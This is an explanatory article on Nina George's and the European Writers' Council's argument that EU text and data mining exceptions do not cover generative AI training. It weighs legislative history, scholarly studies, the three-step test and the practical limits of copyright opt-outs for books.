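# Nina George's argument that EU text and data mining exceptions do not cover generative AI training

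## What does EU law permit, and what does Nina George say it does not?

Nina George is a German novelist and the commissioner for political affairs of the European Writers' Council (EWC), a federation of writers' and translators' associations from 34 countries. She argues that EU copyright law does not allow companies to train generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) on books without the authors' permission. Developers rely on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works for "text and data mining" (TDM) unless the rightholder has objected. George replies that lawmakers did not write Article 4 for generative AI, that training is not TDM, and that authors have no effective way to object.

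George speaks in several capacities. Tsimitakis (2026) introduces her in the interview *Nina George* as the author of *The Little Paris Bookshop*, a novel translated into 36 languages, and as the EWC's political commissioner. She is also the federation's President of Honour and chairs its AI task force. In Germany she has written for Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 16 associations with 16,500 authors and translators. Her own statements need to be distinguished from those that present a resolution of the EWC's members.

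### Why training needs permission or an exception

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers set its internal values by running it over enormous quantities of writing, which they need as files. In *AI Tool Kit for the Book Sector*, an EWC guide for writers and publishers, Bensimon and George (2024) explain that developers scrape texts, convert PDF and e-book files into a uniform format, and copy the results into a corpus, a large body of text. They keep source files so that someone can later check or repeat the work. According to the guide, the software then breaks up the authors' expression during training and stores and reproduces it inside the model. How far a finished model contains the books used to train it is disputed, but the earlier steps are copying in the ordinary sense. The EWC maintains that this copying recurs because developers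 build each new model from scratch and use all the existing works again.

Copyright gives the rightholder the exclusive right to reproduce a work. According to recital 8 (part of the explanatory preamble) of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), hereafter the DSM Directive, text and data mining can involve reproduction, for instance when someone converts data into a standard form. Where it does and no exception applies, the user needs the rightholder's authorisation. Analysing bare facts, or analysing without copying, requires no authorisation. A developer who has assembled a corpus of novels has copied more than bare facts, and so needs a licence or an exception.

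### What the exceptions cover

Article 2(2) of the DSM Directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" for examining digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Those who think this covers AI training can point to how broad the definition is, since training is automated and extracts patterns. Their opponents can point to the requirement that the technique serve to generate information, because one can doubt whether a machine for writing new text is information in that sense.

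Two exceptions use the definition. Article 3 serves research and Article 4 serves everyone else.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Access | The institution must have lawful access | The work must be lawfully accessible |
| Keeping copies | Securely, for research and for verifying results | As long as the mining requires |
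| Rightholder's objection | None; rightholders may only protect the security of their systems | An express reservation (the opt-out) ends the exception for that work |
| Contract terms forbidding TDM | Unenforceable | No such rule |
| German version | Section 60d, Copyright Act | Section 44b, Copyright Act |

The two exceptions permit reproduction and extraction only. Neither gives anyone a right to publish the books or to distribute passages from them.

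Lawful access covers material that the public can read online, but not a copy from a pirate site. To opt out under Article 4(3), the rightholder must reserve the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner", and the article gives machine-readable means as its example for works online. Recital 18 is stricter, since only machine-readable means count as appropriate for content that is publicly available online. These include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. A contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough in other cases, which would include printed books.

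The DSM Directive entered into force on 6 June 2019, and member states had until 7 June 2021 to transpose it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/790*. In Germany, section 60d covers non-commercial scientific research and section 44b covers other purposes, including commercial ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*. Section 44b closely follows Article 4, but it states more explicitly that whoever made the copies must delete them once they are no longer needed for the mining, and that an opt-out for works accessible online is effective only in machine-readable form.

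Both exceptions must also satisfy the three-step test, under which a copyright exception (1) may apply only in certain special cases, (2) must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and (3) must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the rightholder. The test comes from the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty, as the European Writers' Council's *Joint letter to the European Parliament* (2025) explains, and Article 7(2) of the DSM Directive makes it binding on both exceptions. The test gives authors a second argument. Even if training meets the definition of TDM, an author can still argue that the copying conflicts with the normal exploitation of their books if the resulting model floods the market with substitutes for them.

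The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, connects the opt-out to model building. Article 53(1)(c), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under that policy they must, above all, detect and honour opt-outs under Article 4(3), using state-of-the-art technology among other means. Point (d) also requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which follows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists them.

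The AI Act's duty on model builders to honour opt-outs under Article 4 of the DSM Directive is a difficulty for George's argument, because it makes most sense if Article 4 is relevant to building models. Bensimon and George maintain that the Act refers to the Directive in its recitals without formally settling the question. Their account is incomplete, because Article 53 of the Act also refers to the Directive. Still, a duty to respect an author's opt-out does not establish that model builders may use a work whenever its author has not opted out.

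### George's claim, taken apart

George usually delivers her argument in one breath. It contains four propositions:

1. The lawmakers of 2019 did not intend the TDM exception to cover AI development.
2. Developing a generative model is something other than text and data mining.
3. The opt-out does not work for authors.
4. Developers therefore need a licence.

George made her point about intent most directly in the 2026 interview with Tsimitakis, where she said that the exception was introduced "without the intention of covering AI development" and that developers misuse it. Whether the record supports her on intent is disputed. Even if lawmakers clearly did not foresee AI development, that would not settle the matter, because they wrote in recital 3 that legislation should be future-proof so as not to restrict technological development.

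The claim that training is not mining appears in her earliest paper on the subject, George and Hansen (2023), *Anwendungen von fortgeschrittener Informatik („KI“) im Buchsektor* ("Applications of advanced informatics ('AI') in the book sector"), which she wrote with André Hansen for Netzwerk Autorenrechte. Classical text mining, they write, begins with a question and a limited set of documents prepared for it, as in a study of gender roles and stereotypes in novels from the 18th to the 21st century. They argue that developers of large language models neither limit nor prepare their texts in this way, and that making a commercial product, as these developers do, goes far beyond extracting information. A later study by the jurist Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober gave this view a fuller legal and technical basis.

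George's objections to the opt-out are practical. She says that it puts the work and the cost on authors, that no common standard exists for books, and that crawlers (programs that collect text from the web) ignore it. In May 2026 the European Writers' Council (2026) reported that the book sector still had no functioning opt-out system.

If training is not TDM, the need for a licence follows directly from recital 8. Lawmakers' intent serves as support for the reading that training is not TDM. The failure of the opt-out is weaker support for George's argument, because a badly designed objection procedure is a reason to change Article 4 but does not by itself put training outside the article.

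Part of George's complaint would hold even if training counted as TDM. George and Hansen write that at least 174,000 copyrighted titles from pirate sites went into foundation models, the general models on which developers build applications. The TDM exceptions require lawful access, which is a problem for copies from such sites. They add that AI systems and corpora store the works permanently, contrary to the duty under German law to delete them. And on any reading, Article 4 does not permit a developer to copy a book despite a valid opt-out.

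### From clarification to removal

The German paper is dated 4 September 2023. Netzwerk Autorenrechte sent it on 1 March 2024 to members of the Bundestag and to the federal ministries of justice and economic affairs. George and Hansen call it "at least uncertain" whether section 44b permits the use of protected works as training data, and say that in their view it does not. They ask for a clear legal position and for a reform that would oblige users to pay. The network's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Klärung und Anpassung 44b UrhG* (2024) ("Clarification and adjustment of section 44b"), still included both requests in March 2026. The request for payment is hard to reconcile with recital 17 of the DSM Directive, under which member states should not provide compensation for uses under the TDM exceptions. But the recital's reason is that harm from research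 organisations would be minimal, which hardly applies to a commercial developer.

On 9 April 2024 George spoke on a panel with a representative of Google in Namur, at a copyright conference of the Belgian presidency of the EU Council. In her remarks, reported in the European Writers' Council's *EWC at the Copyright Conference of the Belgian Presidency* (2024), she called it "technically and legally highly questionable" whether Article 4 covers the development of large language models, but she still treated the question as open. She accepted that text and data mining can be one of several procedures before AI processing. She said the exception needed "formal clarification" and that, in the meantime, developers who wanted legal certainty should license the works.

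By September 2024 the European Writers' Council (EWC), speaking as a body, was asserting what it had earlier posed as a question. Its *EWC contribution to the AI Office consultation* (2024), dated 24 September and addressed to the Commission office that oversees general-purpose models, declares Articles 3 and 4 "inapplicable" to generative training and cites Dornis and Stober. The EWC classes training without authorisation as copyright infringement, but it still asks the office to have the scope of the exceptions clarified before anyone drafts the code of practice for model providers.

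George addressed a workshop of the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs on 4 June 2025, speaking for the EWC's 53 member organisations following a resolution of their annual meeting in Oslo. "Revamp the TDM exception, as it does not cover generative development at all", she told the committee, according to the European Writers' Council's *EWC at the Workshop Generative AI and Copyright* (2025). She cited Nicola Lucchi, whose study for the committee found that large-scale training far exceeds the scope of the exceptions, according to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* (2025). She also rejected any mandatory or statutory licence, because the freedom to refuse came first. That is hard to reconcile with the German network's request, since an exception with a duty to pay would compensate authors without letting them refuse.

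The demand to remove the exceptions followed in 2026, while the Commission was reviewing the DSM Directive, including its TDM exceptions, as CMS's *Is the EU's copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026) describes. On 1 June, the European Writers' Council's *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026; the anniversary is actually that of the transposition deadline) called on the Commission to "remove the non-applicable TDM exception(s)" and to allow entirely voluntary licensing. The paper quotes George on the trade in training data, but the removal demand is the federation's. The introduction to the interview four days later also attributes the demand to the EWC. In the interview, George says that "only 'yes' means yes". The federation repeated the demand on 1 July in its *8 Demands for a sustainable future of Authors' Right* (2026).

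The reading of the law changed little between 2023 and 2026. The confidence behind it changed more, and the proposed remedy changed most. The EWC most likely asked for the exception to be removed, even though it argues that the exception does not apply, because it no longer expected the Commission to adopt its reading. In the June paper, it accuses the Commission of still defending the opposite one. Removing both exceptions would affect much more than AI. The researcher counting stereotypes in old and new novels would also lose a statutory permission, at least for the books still in copyright.

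### Why the EWC still advises authors to opt out

The EWC denies that Article 4 covers generative training, but it still tells authors to use the opt-out that Article 4 provides. Bensimon and George recommend declaring the opt-out "as a precautionary measure" until someone with authority settles the scope of the exception.

Lawyers would call this arguing in the alternative. If the EWC is right about Article 4, a developer needs a licence whether or not the author has opted out. If the EWC is wrong, a developer can use any lawfully accessible copy without permission or payment unless the author has opted out, in which case the author can still refuse or sell a licence. Opting out is therefore legally safer for an author who does not know which reading will prevail, though it takes time and money.

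An opt-out might still look like an admission that Article 4 governs training. The guide's sample contract clauses reduce that risk. One withholds the right to commercial TDM under Article 4. Another separately reserves scraping, copying, storage and "algorithm programming", the guide's term for training, including for generative AI. An author who signs a contract with both clauses has objected under Article 4 in case it applies, and has also put on record that training is a different use, which the contract does not license.

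## Is training a generative model text and data mining?

### What the lawmakers intended

George's claim about intent rests mostly on what politicians have said to authors. In the interview with Tsimitakis, she says members of the European Parliament (MEPs) now explain that they never meant "to rob all the cultural works". The European Writers' Council (EWC), a federation, gives a longer account in its *Feedback of the EWC on the DRAFT REPORT on Copyright* (2025). By its account, it warned MEPs during the final negotiations in 2019 that technology companies would abuse the exception to develop software that competes with authors, and the MEPs replied that this was not the intention.

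Axel Voss is the most useful witness for this account because he steered the DSM Directive through Parliament as its rapporteur. In February 2025 he told The Guardian that the exception was meant for limited private use, and that bringing it into the AI Act was "a misunderstanding". The European Writers' Council repeated the remark that month in *EWC urges UK Government* (2025), but swapped his roles, calling him rapporteur for the AI Act and shadow rapporteur (a negotiator for another political group) for the directive.

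"Limited private use" poorly describes the text that Voss negotiated, because Article 4 is open to anyone, for any purpose. In recital 18, the lawmakers observed that private and public bodies already used TDM widely, including to make business decisions and develop new applications or technologies, and they gave private-sector innovation as a reason for the exception. Voss may well be right that nobody in the negotiations pictured a chatbot writing novels, though he was recalling them six years later, and Parliament was only one of the two legislators.

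The EWC's account of how Article 4 came about does not help much either. In its June 2026 paper, the European Writers' Council writes that the Dutch delegation, encouraged by a "Microsoft Alliance", squeezed the provision in at the last stage of the talks. If so, the people who wanted Article 4 had the technology industry in mind. The EWC has also argued both that Parliament "did not foresee" generative AI and that it had itself warned MEPs about competing software. The two can be reconciled, since a warning about software in general is not a forecast of ChatGPT, but a legislature that hears such a warning and leaves the text open has hardly ruled the use out. George weakens the point further when she tells Tsimitakis that large language models "have been around for decades" and gives ELIZA as her example. (ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, followed handwritten rules and learned nothing from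 books.)

Felix Reda, who sat in Parliament during the negotiations, remembers them differently. Reda told Infojustice that supporting AI innovation was an express objective and that the negotiators discussed generative applications, mainly automated text generation and voice assistants. Both accounts are politicians' recollections, but the documents tend to support Reda's. In its 2021 memorandum explaining section 44b to the Bundestag, the German government mentioned machine learning, the technique behind all current AI models. However, a national memorandum cannot determine the meaning of an EU term, and many uses of machine learning don't generate anything that competes with a novel.

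The AI Act is harder to reconcile with George's argument, because legislators knew about ChatGPT when they finalised it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) quotes a recital from the draft, under which TDM techniques "may be used extensively" in training to retrieve and analyse protected content. On its own, the recital fits George's concession in Namur that mining can precede AI processing, but the duty in Article 53(1)(c) to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive fits less well. Dornis responds in heise online's *Copyright and AI training* that nobody had examined the technology thoroughly when the Act was finalised. That may be true, but legislation is binding even when legislators understood the subject badly. In a draft report of June 2025, Voss complained that the Act's reference to the directive was "inadequate", which criticises the link but also acknowledges that it exists. The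 think tank Open Future maintains in *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) that the exception Voss helped create covered AI training all along.

Italy has since addressed the point in a law of September 2025, which permits copying for text and data mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI". Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group that defends the exception, cites the law as explicit confirmation that the exception applies to generative AI. But the wording could mean using AI to mine texts rather than mining texts to build AI.

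The call for future-proof legislation in recital 3 suggests that the exceptions can cover uses lawmakers did not foresee, and so does the way EU law is interpreted. A term such as TDM takes its ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the provision's aims, as the law professor Stieper explains in *Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Text- und Data-Mining, insbesondere für das KI-Training* (2025), an opinion for the German Library Association. Under that method, the intentions of individual negotiators carry little weight. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by a group of independent scholars, accepts that lawmakers could not fully have anticipated generative AI in 2019 but still concludes that the exceptions can cover parts of its training.

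George's argument is stronger if it rests on the aim of Article 4 rather than on anyone's recollection. Lawmakers settled on an exception that requires no payment when mining usually produced statistics and search tools, which do not compete with the works mined. If the products of mining now compete with those works, a court has some reason to read the exception narrowly.

### Whom exceptions are for

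George has a separate objection, more about fairness than definitions. She told The Guardian in February 2025 that copyright exceptions were originally there to balance authors' interests against the public's, for instance by letting schools photocopy texts. With the AI exceptions, she said, "business interest will be served for the first time". The European Writers' Council (EWC) reproduces her remarks in *EWC, ESCA, CEATL and EU MEPs slammed AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). The EWC took up the argument in its response to a British government consultation, contrasting Article 4 with public lending, private copying and the Marrakesh Treaty, which helps visually impaired readers obtain accessible books.

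"For the first time" is an overstatement, because the EU's 2001 copyright directive already exempts the temporary copies that network operators make when they transmit works, and newspapers and commercial publishers rely on the right to quote every day. The EWC also doesn't think that a public purpose justifies free use, since it wants authors to be paid under the teaching exception too.

Still, as George points out, Article 4 is unusual in letting companies copy any number of whole works for profit and without payment, while the public benefits only if the resulting products are useful. This does little to show what "text and data mining" means, because lawmakers are free to help business, and recital 18 suggests that they wanted to. It matters more under the three-step test, which considers authors' legitimate interests.

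### The study by Dornis and Stober

*Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle* ("Copyright and the training of generative AI models"; Dornis and Stober, 2024) presents the most detailed case that training falls outside the definition. Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hanover, wrote the legal chapters, and Sebastian Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg, wrote the technical one. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of 45 organisations that represent about 140,000 authors and performers, commissioned the work in spring 2024 and presented it in the European Parliament on 5 September, according to its *Study Reveals* (2024). The two professors state that the views are theirs alone, though the alliance had an interest in their conclusion.

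They find acts relevant to copyright at four stages:

1. Developers collect, prepare and store works as training data.
2. During pre-training and later fine-tuning, copies of works arise inside the model.
3. When people use the finished model, its output may reproduce works from the training data.
4. A company that offers the model online or for download makes the works copied inside it available to the public.

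On almost any reading, the TDM exceptions do not cover the model's output or the offering of the model, so the dispute is about collection and training. Dornis and Stober argue that Article 4 does not cover these either, mainly because of a distinction between semantic and syntactic information. Semantic information is what a text is about. Syntactic information, as they use the term, is the author's choice and order of words, which is where most of the copyright in a novel lies. They argue that TDM is designed to extract semantic information, whereas generative training also extracts syntactic information and represents it in the model.

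Their historical chapter supports the same reading. One heading calls the directive a relic of the "AI Stone Age", and another states as an axiom of method that a provision's objective purpose takes precedence. So even the study George's allies rely on does not treat what lawmakers foresaw as decisive for the argument.

They also argue that Article 4 cannot excuse training that took place before 7 June 2021, even if it covers training now, because developers exploited works without any valid exception before the directive. This argument is strong for commercial developers. It needs qualifying for research in Germany, where, as Stieper notes, a national TDM exception for research had applied since March 2018.

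### One sentence, analysed twice

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The old lighthouse keeper counted the ships that never came."

A word-frequency study turns an author's sentence into a table of counts: "the" twice, and "old", "lighthouse", "keeper", "counted", "ships", "that", "never" and "came" once each. Combined across many novels, such tables can show that lighthouses became less common in fiction or that fictional keepers are usually old. They don't record word order. "The ships never counted the old lighthouse keeper that came" would produce the same table, so nobody could rebuild the author's sentence from it.

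Next-word training keeps the order. The model receives "The" and has to predict "old", then receives "The old" and has to predict "lighthouse", and so on, which makes nine predictions for ten words. (Real systems work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) For each prediction the software calculates an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the author's actual next word. If the model gives "ships" a probability of 2 per cent after "The old lighthouse keeper counted the", the error is about 3.9. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that "ships" becomes more likely in that position. Over the whole sentence, training reduces the sum

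L = −Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

and this sum is smallest when the model, given the first word, would recite the rest exactly.

The example supports Dornis and Stober, because every adjustment is aimed at the author's particular choice of words. It also supports their opponents, because one sentence among billions changes the parameters very little. What remains is usually a general pattern that nobody owns, such as that plural nouns often follow "counted the" or that ships belong near lighthouses.

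*Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025), a later overview for music technology researchers, summarises experiments on how much training text language models memorise word for word. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted models with excerpts from their training data. Within a family of models, the larger ones memorised two to five times as much as the smaller ones. Passages were easier to extract when they occurred repeatedly in the data or when the prompt included more of the preceding text. On this evidence, a line quoted on thousands of websites is much more likely to be extractable than a line from a rarely quoted novel.

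Models therefore memorise some of their training text, but not all of it. Stober and Dornis treat memorisation as a separate problem that would remain even if Article 4 covered training. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training itself is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. He adds that more empirical evidence on the technical steps would be valuable, but the experiments already show that his claim is wrong for some passages. His argument also does not address the copies in the corpus.

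### How the EWC used the study

Authors' organisations adopted the study's findings within weeks. CEATL, the European federation of literary translators' associations, announced them on 9 September 2024 under the headline *AI Training is Copyright Infringement* and named the funder. Later that month, the European Writers' Council repeated the study's grounds (the statutory language, the conception of the exception and its rationale) in almost the same words in its submission to the AI Office. It also used the point about time to demand that developers delete datasets compiled before the exceptions applied, although the submission mostly gives that date as 6 July 2021, which is a month late.

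In its response to the British consultation in February 2025, the European Writers' Council repeated the study's list of copying stages and its passage on syntactic information nearly word for word. In the published statement, the Council called the work "a significant academic study" and did not mention who commissioned it. By July 2025 it was citing Dornis and Stober together with Nicola Lucchi's study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, and it told MEPs that the two "confirm this sufficiently".

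Lucchi's study adds independent weight because the committee, not an authors' group, commissioned it. But Complete Music Update's *No copyright exception for AI training in European law says new report* quotes the study as finding that lawmakers did not design the exception "to accommodate the expressive and synthetic nature of generative AI training". Munch (2025), in *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright*, describes the result as a "legal mismatch". One can accept both descriptions and still think that the words of Article 4 cover training.

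Dornis and Stober are more candid about their position than the organisations that cite them. In the 2026 revision of their overview, they acknowledge that "the prevailing view" in Europe is that the TDM exception applies, and disclose that Initiative Urheberrecht funded the original study.

### What other scholars reply

In Germany, a large majority of legal commentators accept that the TDM exceptions apply in principle to AI training. Stieper lists 14 authors or teams who hold this view, including himself, three who reject it and two who are critical. The federal government also sides with the majority. A headcount proves little, but some lawyers evidently saw the connection between the exceptions and AI training soon after the directive passed. Two of the 14 published in 2020, and another wrote a book on "creative machines" and copyright in 2021, well before ChatGPT.

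The majority relies on the breadth of the definition. A language model's parameters record correlations in its training data, and the definition's wording is not limited to semantic information. Stieper's counterexample is authorship attribution, in which scholars compare habits of phrasing to work out who wrote an anonymous text. This is classical text mining, and it analyses syntax. If the law covered only semantic information, it would exclude one of the best-known uses of text mining.

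Reda goes further and calls the distinction indefensible because copyright does not protect syntactic information. That is true of grammar and general habits of style. But Dornis and Stober use "syntactic" to mean the author's own sequence of words, which copyright does protect in the lighthouse keeper's sentence. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what the word means.

Authorship attribution seems to have influenced Stober and Dornis's argument, or at least their later overview has a different emphasis. They now grant that some mining tasks analyse expression, including style, and they distinguish training by its purpose. In their view, the purpose of mining is to discover something, while generative training is meant to produce output that resembles the data, and the resulting model "cannot directly be used to discover interesting patterns". Stober had already told heise online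 in 2024 that training yields no new insights. This is close to what George and Hansen wrote in 2023 about mining that begins with a question.

Purpose is a better dividing line than syntax, but the definition contains no rule for mixed purposes. The same language model can write a story, classify reviews as friendly or hostile, or guess who wrote an anonymous letter, and its developer may intend all of these uses when training begins.

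The majority view also has a weakness, which Stieper himself points out. A generative model uses the patterns it has found to make new content but does not output the patterns themselves, and its workings are often called a black box. He therefore considers it doubtful whether anyone obtains information "from" the analysis, as the German definition requires. Of the objections based on the wording, this one seems the most promising for George, more so than the distinction that the EWC has copied into its submissions.

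The European Copyright Society takes a middle position. Its members consider the TDM exceptions applicable to the development of generative models, because the definition of TDM is broad and the AI Act presupposes that the exceptions apply, but "not necessarily covering all aspects of it". In their view, each act of copying must itself qualify as mining, the exceptions do not cover generating output or marketing a finished model, and the legal status of memorisation is uncertain. The society also wants the EU to reaffirm fair remuneration for authors throughout a model's life. Its position is incompatible with George's broad claim but supports much of what she is asking for.

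### The three-step test

Even if training counts as text and data mining, the three-step test still applies. Dornis and Stober argue that training fails the second step because the comprehensive use of an author's expression conflicts with the normal exploitation of the work. In 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body separate from the EU, cited the test when it doubted whether the exceptions apply to generative AI.

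In Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, an October 2025 debate between two copyright scholars, Martin Senftleben rejected the claim that training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works. He argued that the three-step test protects the market for a particular work. In his view, a model that produces large numbers of novels in a similar style competes with authors only through ideas and styles, which copyright leaves free for everyone to use. If the output copies protected passages, the author can sue over the output without relying on the test.

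Senftleben also warned that if authors won, lawmakers could not save the exception by requiring payment, because an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation is not permitted at all. Developers could then train on free material and a few large licensed catalogues, and writers outside those deals would face the same competition and receive nothing. He prefers to rely on the third step of the test, unreasonable prejudice. Since the 1967 conference that first adopted the test, lawyers have recognised that payment can reduce such prejudice to a permissible level. A levy or statutory licence would provide that payment, and collecting societies would distribute it.

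Eleonora Rosati replied twelve days later in The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI*. She argued that normal exploitation includes emerging and potential markets, as a World Trade Organization panel found in a dispute over a United States exception, and that a market for training licences already exists. She pointed to deals between AI developers and publishers such as Axel Springer and the Financial Times, and to new collective licences. She also argued that payment would not be enough, because copyright is a right to prevent uses and an author who can only collect money has lost something that the third step protects. Rosati did not condemn all training, and distinguished a tool that helps doctors with diagnoses from a service that produces songs to replace human ones.

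Her evidence of a market is solid, but it does not fully support her argument. If every use that someone might pay for counted as normal exploitation, hardly any exception would be permissible. Article 4 itself allows for licensing, because rightholders who opt out can sell licences. The European Copyright Society observed in January 2025 that uncertainty about the opt-out was one of the factors pushing developers towards licensing. Some of these deals may therefore reflect doubts about the law, which would make them weak evidence of what the law means.

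Rosati is much closer to George on consent than Senftleben is. Senftleben's levy would pay authors without asking their permission, which George rejects. The European Copyright Society's reading of the test would also disappoint her. The society holds that competition from a finished model's output is legally irrelevant to Article 4, because the test concerns the mining and not what companies sell afterwards. On this reading, only lost income from licensing works for mining might count. The assessment would therefore exclude the harm that George and the EWC complain about most, the flood of machine-written books.

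## Why does George say the opt-out fails authors, and what does she want instead?

The opt-out matters most if George is wrong about the law and Article 4 does cover training. According to the European Writers' Council, she told the Namur conference in April 2024 that the opt-out was an umbrella "with loopholes".

### What George told the Namur conference

George said authors and publishers have to do all the work and pay for it. Lawyers have to adapt old and new contracts, and someone has to change the e-book files, the publisher's website and the data sent to online bookshops. The work is ongoing because new crawlers appear every year. In September 2024 the European Writers' Council estimated that adding reservations to existing books would cost "hundreds of millions of euros". It showed no calculation, but it counted 13.5 million books, so the estimate works out to roughly 15 to 70 euros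 each, which is plausible for amending a contract and reissuing a file. That is a much larger share of the income from a book that sells twenty copies a year than from a bestseller.

Another problem is the stock of existing books, which George put at 13.8 million in Europe, with half a million new titles a year. Books from before the directive carry no reservation, because nobody had a reason to write one. Even if every new title carried one, it would take more than 27 years for the marked books to match the existing stock in number. George asked whether lawmakers should set a cut-off date, and what should happen to books from the summer of 2021 that developers had already used.

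She also asked what "machine-readable" means for a book, whether text, codes, barcodes or optical symbols, and which machines should be able to read it. Publishers have taken different approaches. According to the EWC, some large groups put a sentence in the e-book's imprint, the page with the copyright notice. Others use TDMRep, a protocol published through the web standards body W3C that attaches a reservation to a web page or e-book file but is not an ISO standard. Others rely on robots.txt, a text file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should avoid, and try to accommodate hundreds of crawlers that interpret it differently. Bensimon and George warn that crawlers may not understand a sentence in the imprint. Courts have begun to rule on whether plain language is enough.

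George's last objection in Namur was that nobody can check whether crawlers obey opt-outs. In 2024 the EWC called their compliance unproven, but by June 2026 George was telling Tsimitakis that "our 'no' is ignored". The AI Act's transparency rules do little to help authors check. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a developer's public summary should list the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped. An author whose work is on a minor website won't find the site listed, and a list of domains doesn't name books. Companies that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice have promised to respect robots.txt, but not every company has signed.

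The EU's own intellectual property office, the EUIPO, has since confirmed much of this in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a study written by researchers in Turin. They compared opt-out methods on 17 criteria and found that none had become the standard and none helps to enforce a reservation. Rightholders and developers broadly agreed that robots.txt was a stopgap. It distinguishes poorly between uses, depends on whoever manages the website, and works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly. But the researchers also describe TDM as a central part of developing generative AI, which contradicts George's legal argument that the TDM exceptions do not cover AI training.

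### Who may object

The EWC insists that the right to opt out belongs to the author first, because authors never granted their publishers any right to TDM. It calls the opt-out part of the author's "non-waivable rights". That goes beyond Article 4(3), which refers only to "rightholders" without ranking them, so a publisher with exclusive rights probably qualifies too. In practice an author can do little alone, because the publisher controls the e-book file and the bookshop controls the page where it is sold. Bensimon and George therefore advise authors to demand the opt-out from their publishers in writing.

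Libraries and universities can also leave works without an opt-out. The EWC accuses institutions of refusing to attach opt-outs to the out-of-commerce books they digitise. A university could also copy a novel under Article 3, which gives authors no opt-out, and pass the copy to a company. The EUIPO's researchers call this risk "data laundering". George adds that the EU's Horizon research programme requires open access publication, which in her view rules out an opt-out for the authors it funds.

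### A novel from 2018

Suppose a novel came out in 2018 as a print book, an e-book and an audiobook, none with a reservation of rights, and the author now asks the publisher to add one everywhere. Bensimon and George recommend several places to put it, but each fails to cover some cases.

| Where the reservation goes | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint of the next print run | People who open a new copy | Every copy sold since 2018, and probably all crawlers |
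| Metadata or TDMRep in the e-book file | Files sold from now on | Files already sold, and copies that have lost their metadata |
| Metadata of the audiobook | Recordings sold from now on | Older recordings, and transcripts of any recording |
| robots.txt, TDMRep and terms on the websites of the publisher and bookshops | Crawlers that visit those pages and obey | The same text on any other website |
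| ISCC, a code derived from the content, with a declaration in an external database | Potentially any copy in any format | Developers who do not look the code up |

The EWC recommends the ISCC (International Standard Content Code) because the opt-out declaration is stored outside the file and so cannot be stripped from it. The EUIPO's researchers call such methods "asset-based". They call methods such as robots.txt "location-based", because these apply to a web address rather than to a book.

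Suppose a pirate site scans a print copy from 2018 and posts the text. The scan contains no reservation, so even a crawler that respects opt-outs would not find one. George used almost the same example in Namur, but legally it is the easiest case, because Article 4 does not cover pirated copies, whether or not the author has opted out. The European Parliament endorsed this reading in its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The author's problem is finding out that a developer took the scan.

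The case is harder when a lawful copy carries no opt-out signal, for example when a library has put a digitised edition online. Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only if the rightholder has not reserved the use of the work, which suggests that one reservation protects the novel wherever it appears. A developer would answer that a notice on the publisher's website is not "appropriate" if people who find the library's copy cannot see it. In the law journal article *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, Bersh (2024) notes that an effective reservation may well exist somewhere other than where the developer found the text. Rightholders and developers are therefore both left unsure whether a reservation covers the library's copy.

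### Books published before June 2021

The EWC would like writers not to have to opt out for older books at all. In its 2024 submission, it proposed a "time wall" that would exclude everything published before the exceptions took effect. It also repeated Dornis and Stober's point that the exceptions do not apply retroactively. Article 26 of the DSM Directive treats these two points differently.

Article 26(1) applies the directive to all works that national copyright law protects on or after 7 June 2021. That includes the novel from 2018 and virtually every book by a living author, so the novel's publication date does not take it outside Article 4. Article 26(2) leaves untouched any acts concluded and rights acquired before 7 June 2021. The EWC is therefore right that Article 4 cannot excuse a copy that a developer made in 2019, but Article 4 could still apply to a copy of the same novel made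 in 2024. The time wall, which the EWC calls "desirable", would need new legislation.

The submission goes further and claims that anything developers gathered before the cut-off was "not legally accessed". That confuses access with copying. Someone who opened a public web page in 2019 had lawful access to it, even if copying it required a licence.

The EWC points out that developers use the old works again for every new model. Each round of copying since June 2021 is a new act, and Article 4 can apply to it if the developer had lawful access. But because each round is new, an author who opts out today can object to the next one. An opt-out comes too late for models that already exist, and Bersh reported in 2024 that making a large model forget a particular work was still very difficult.

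### Is the opt-out a forbidden formality?

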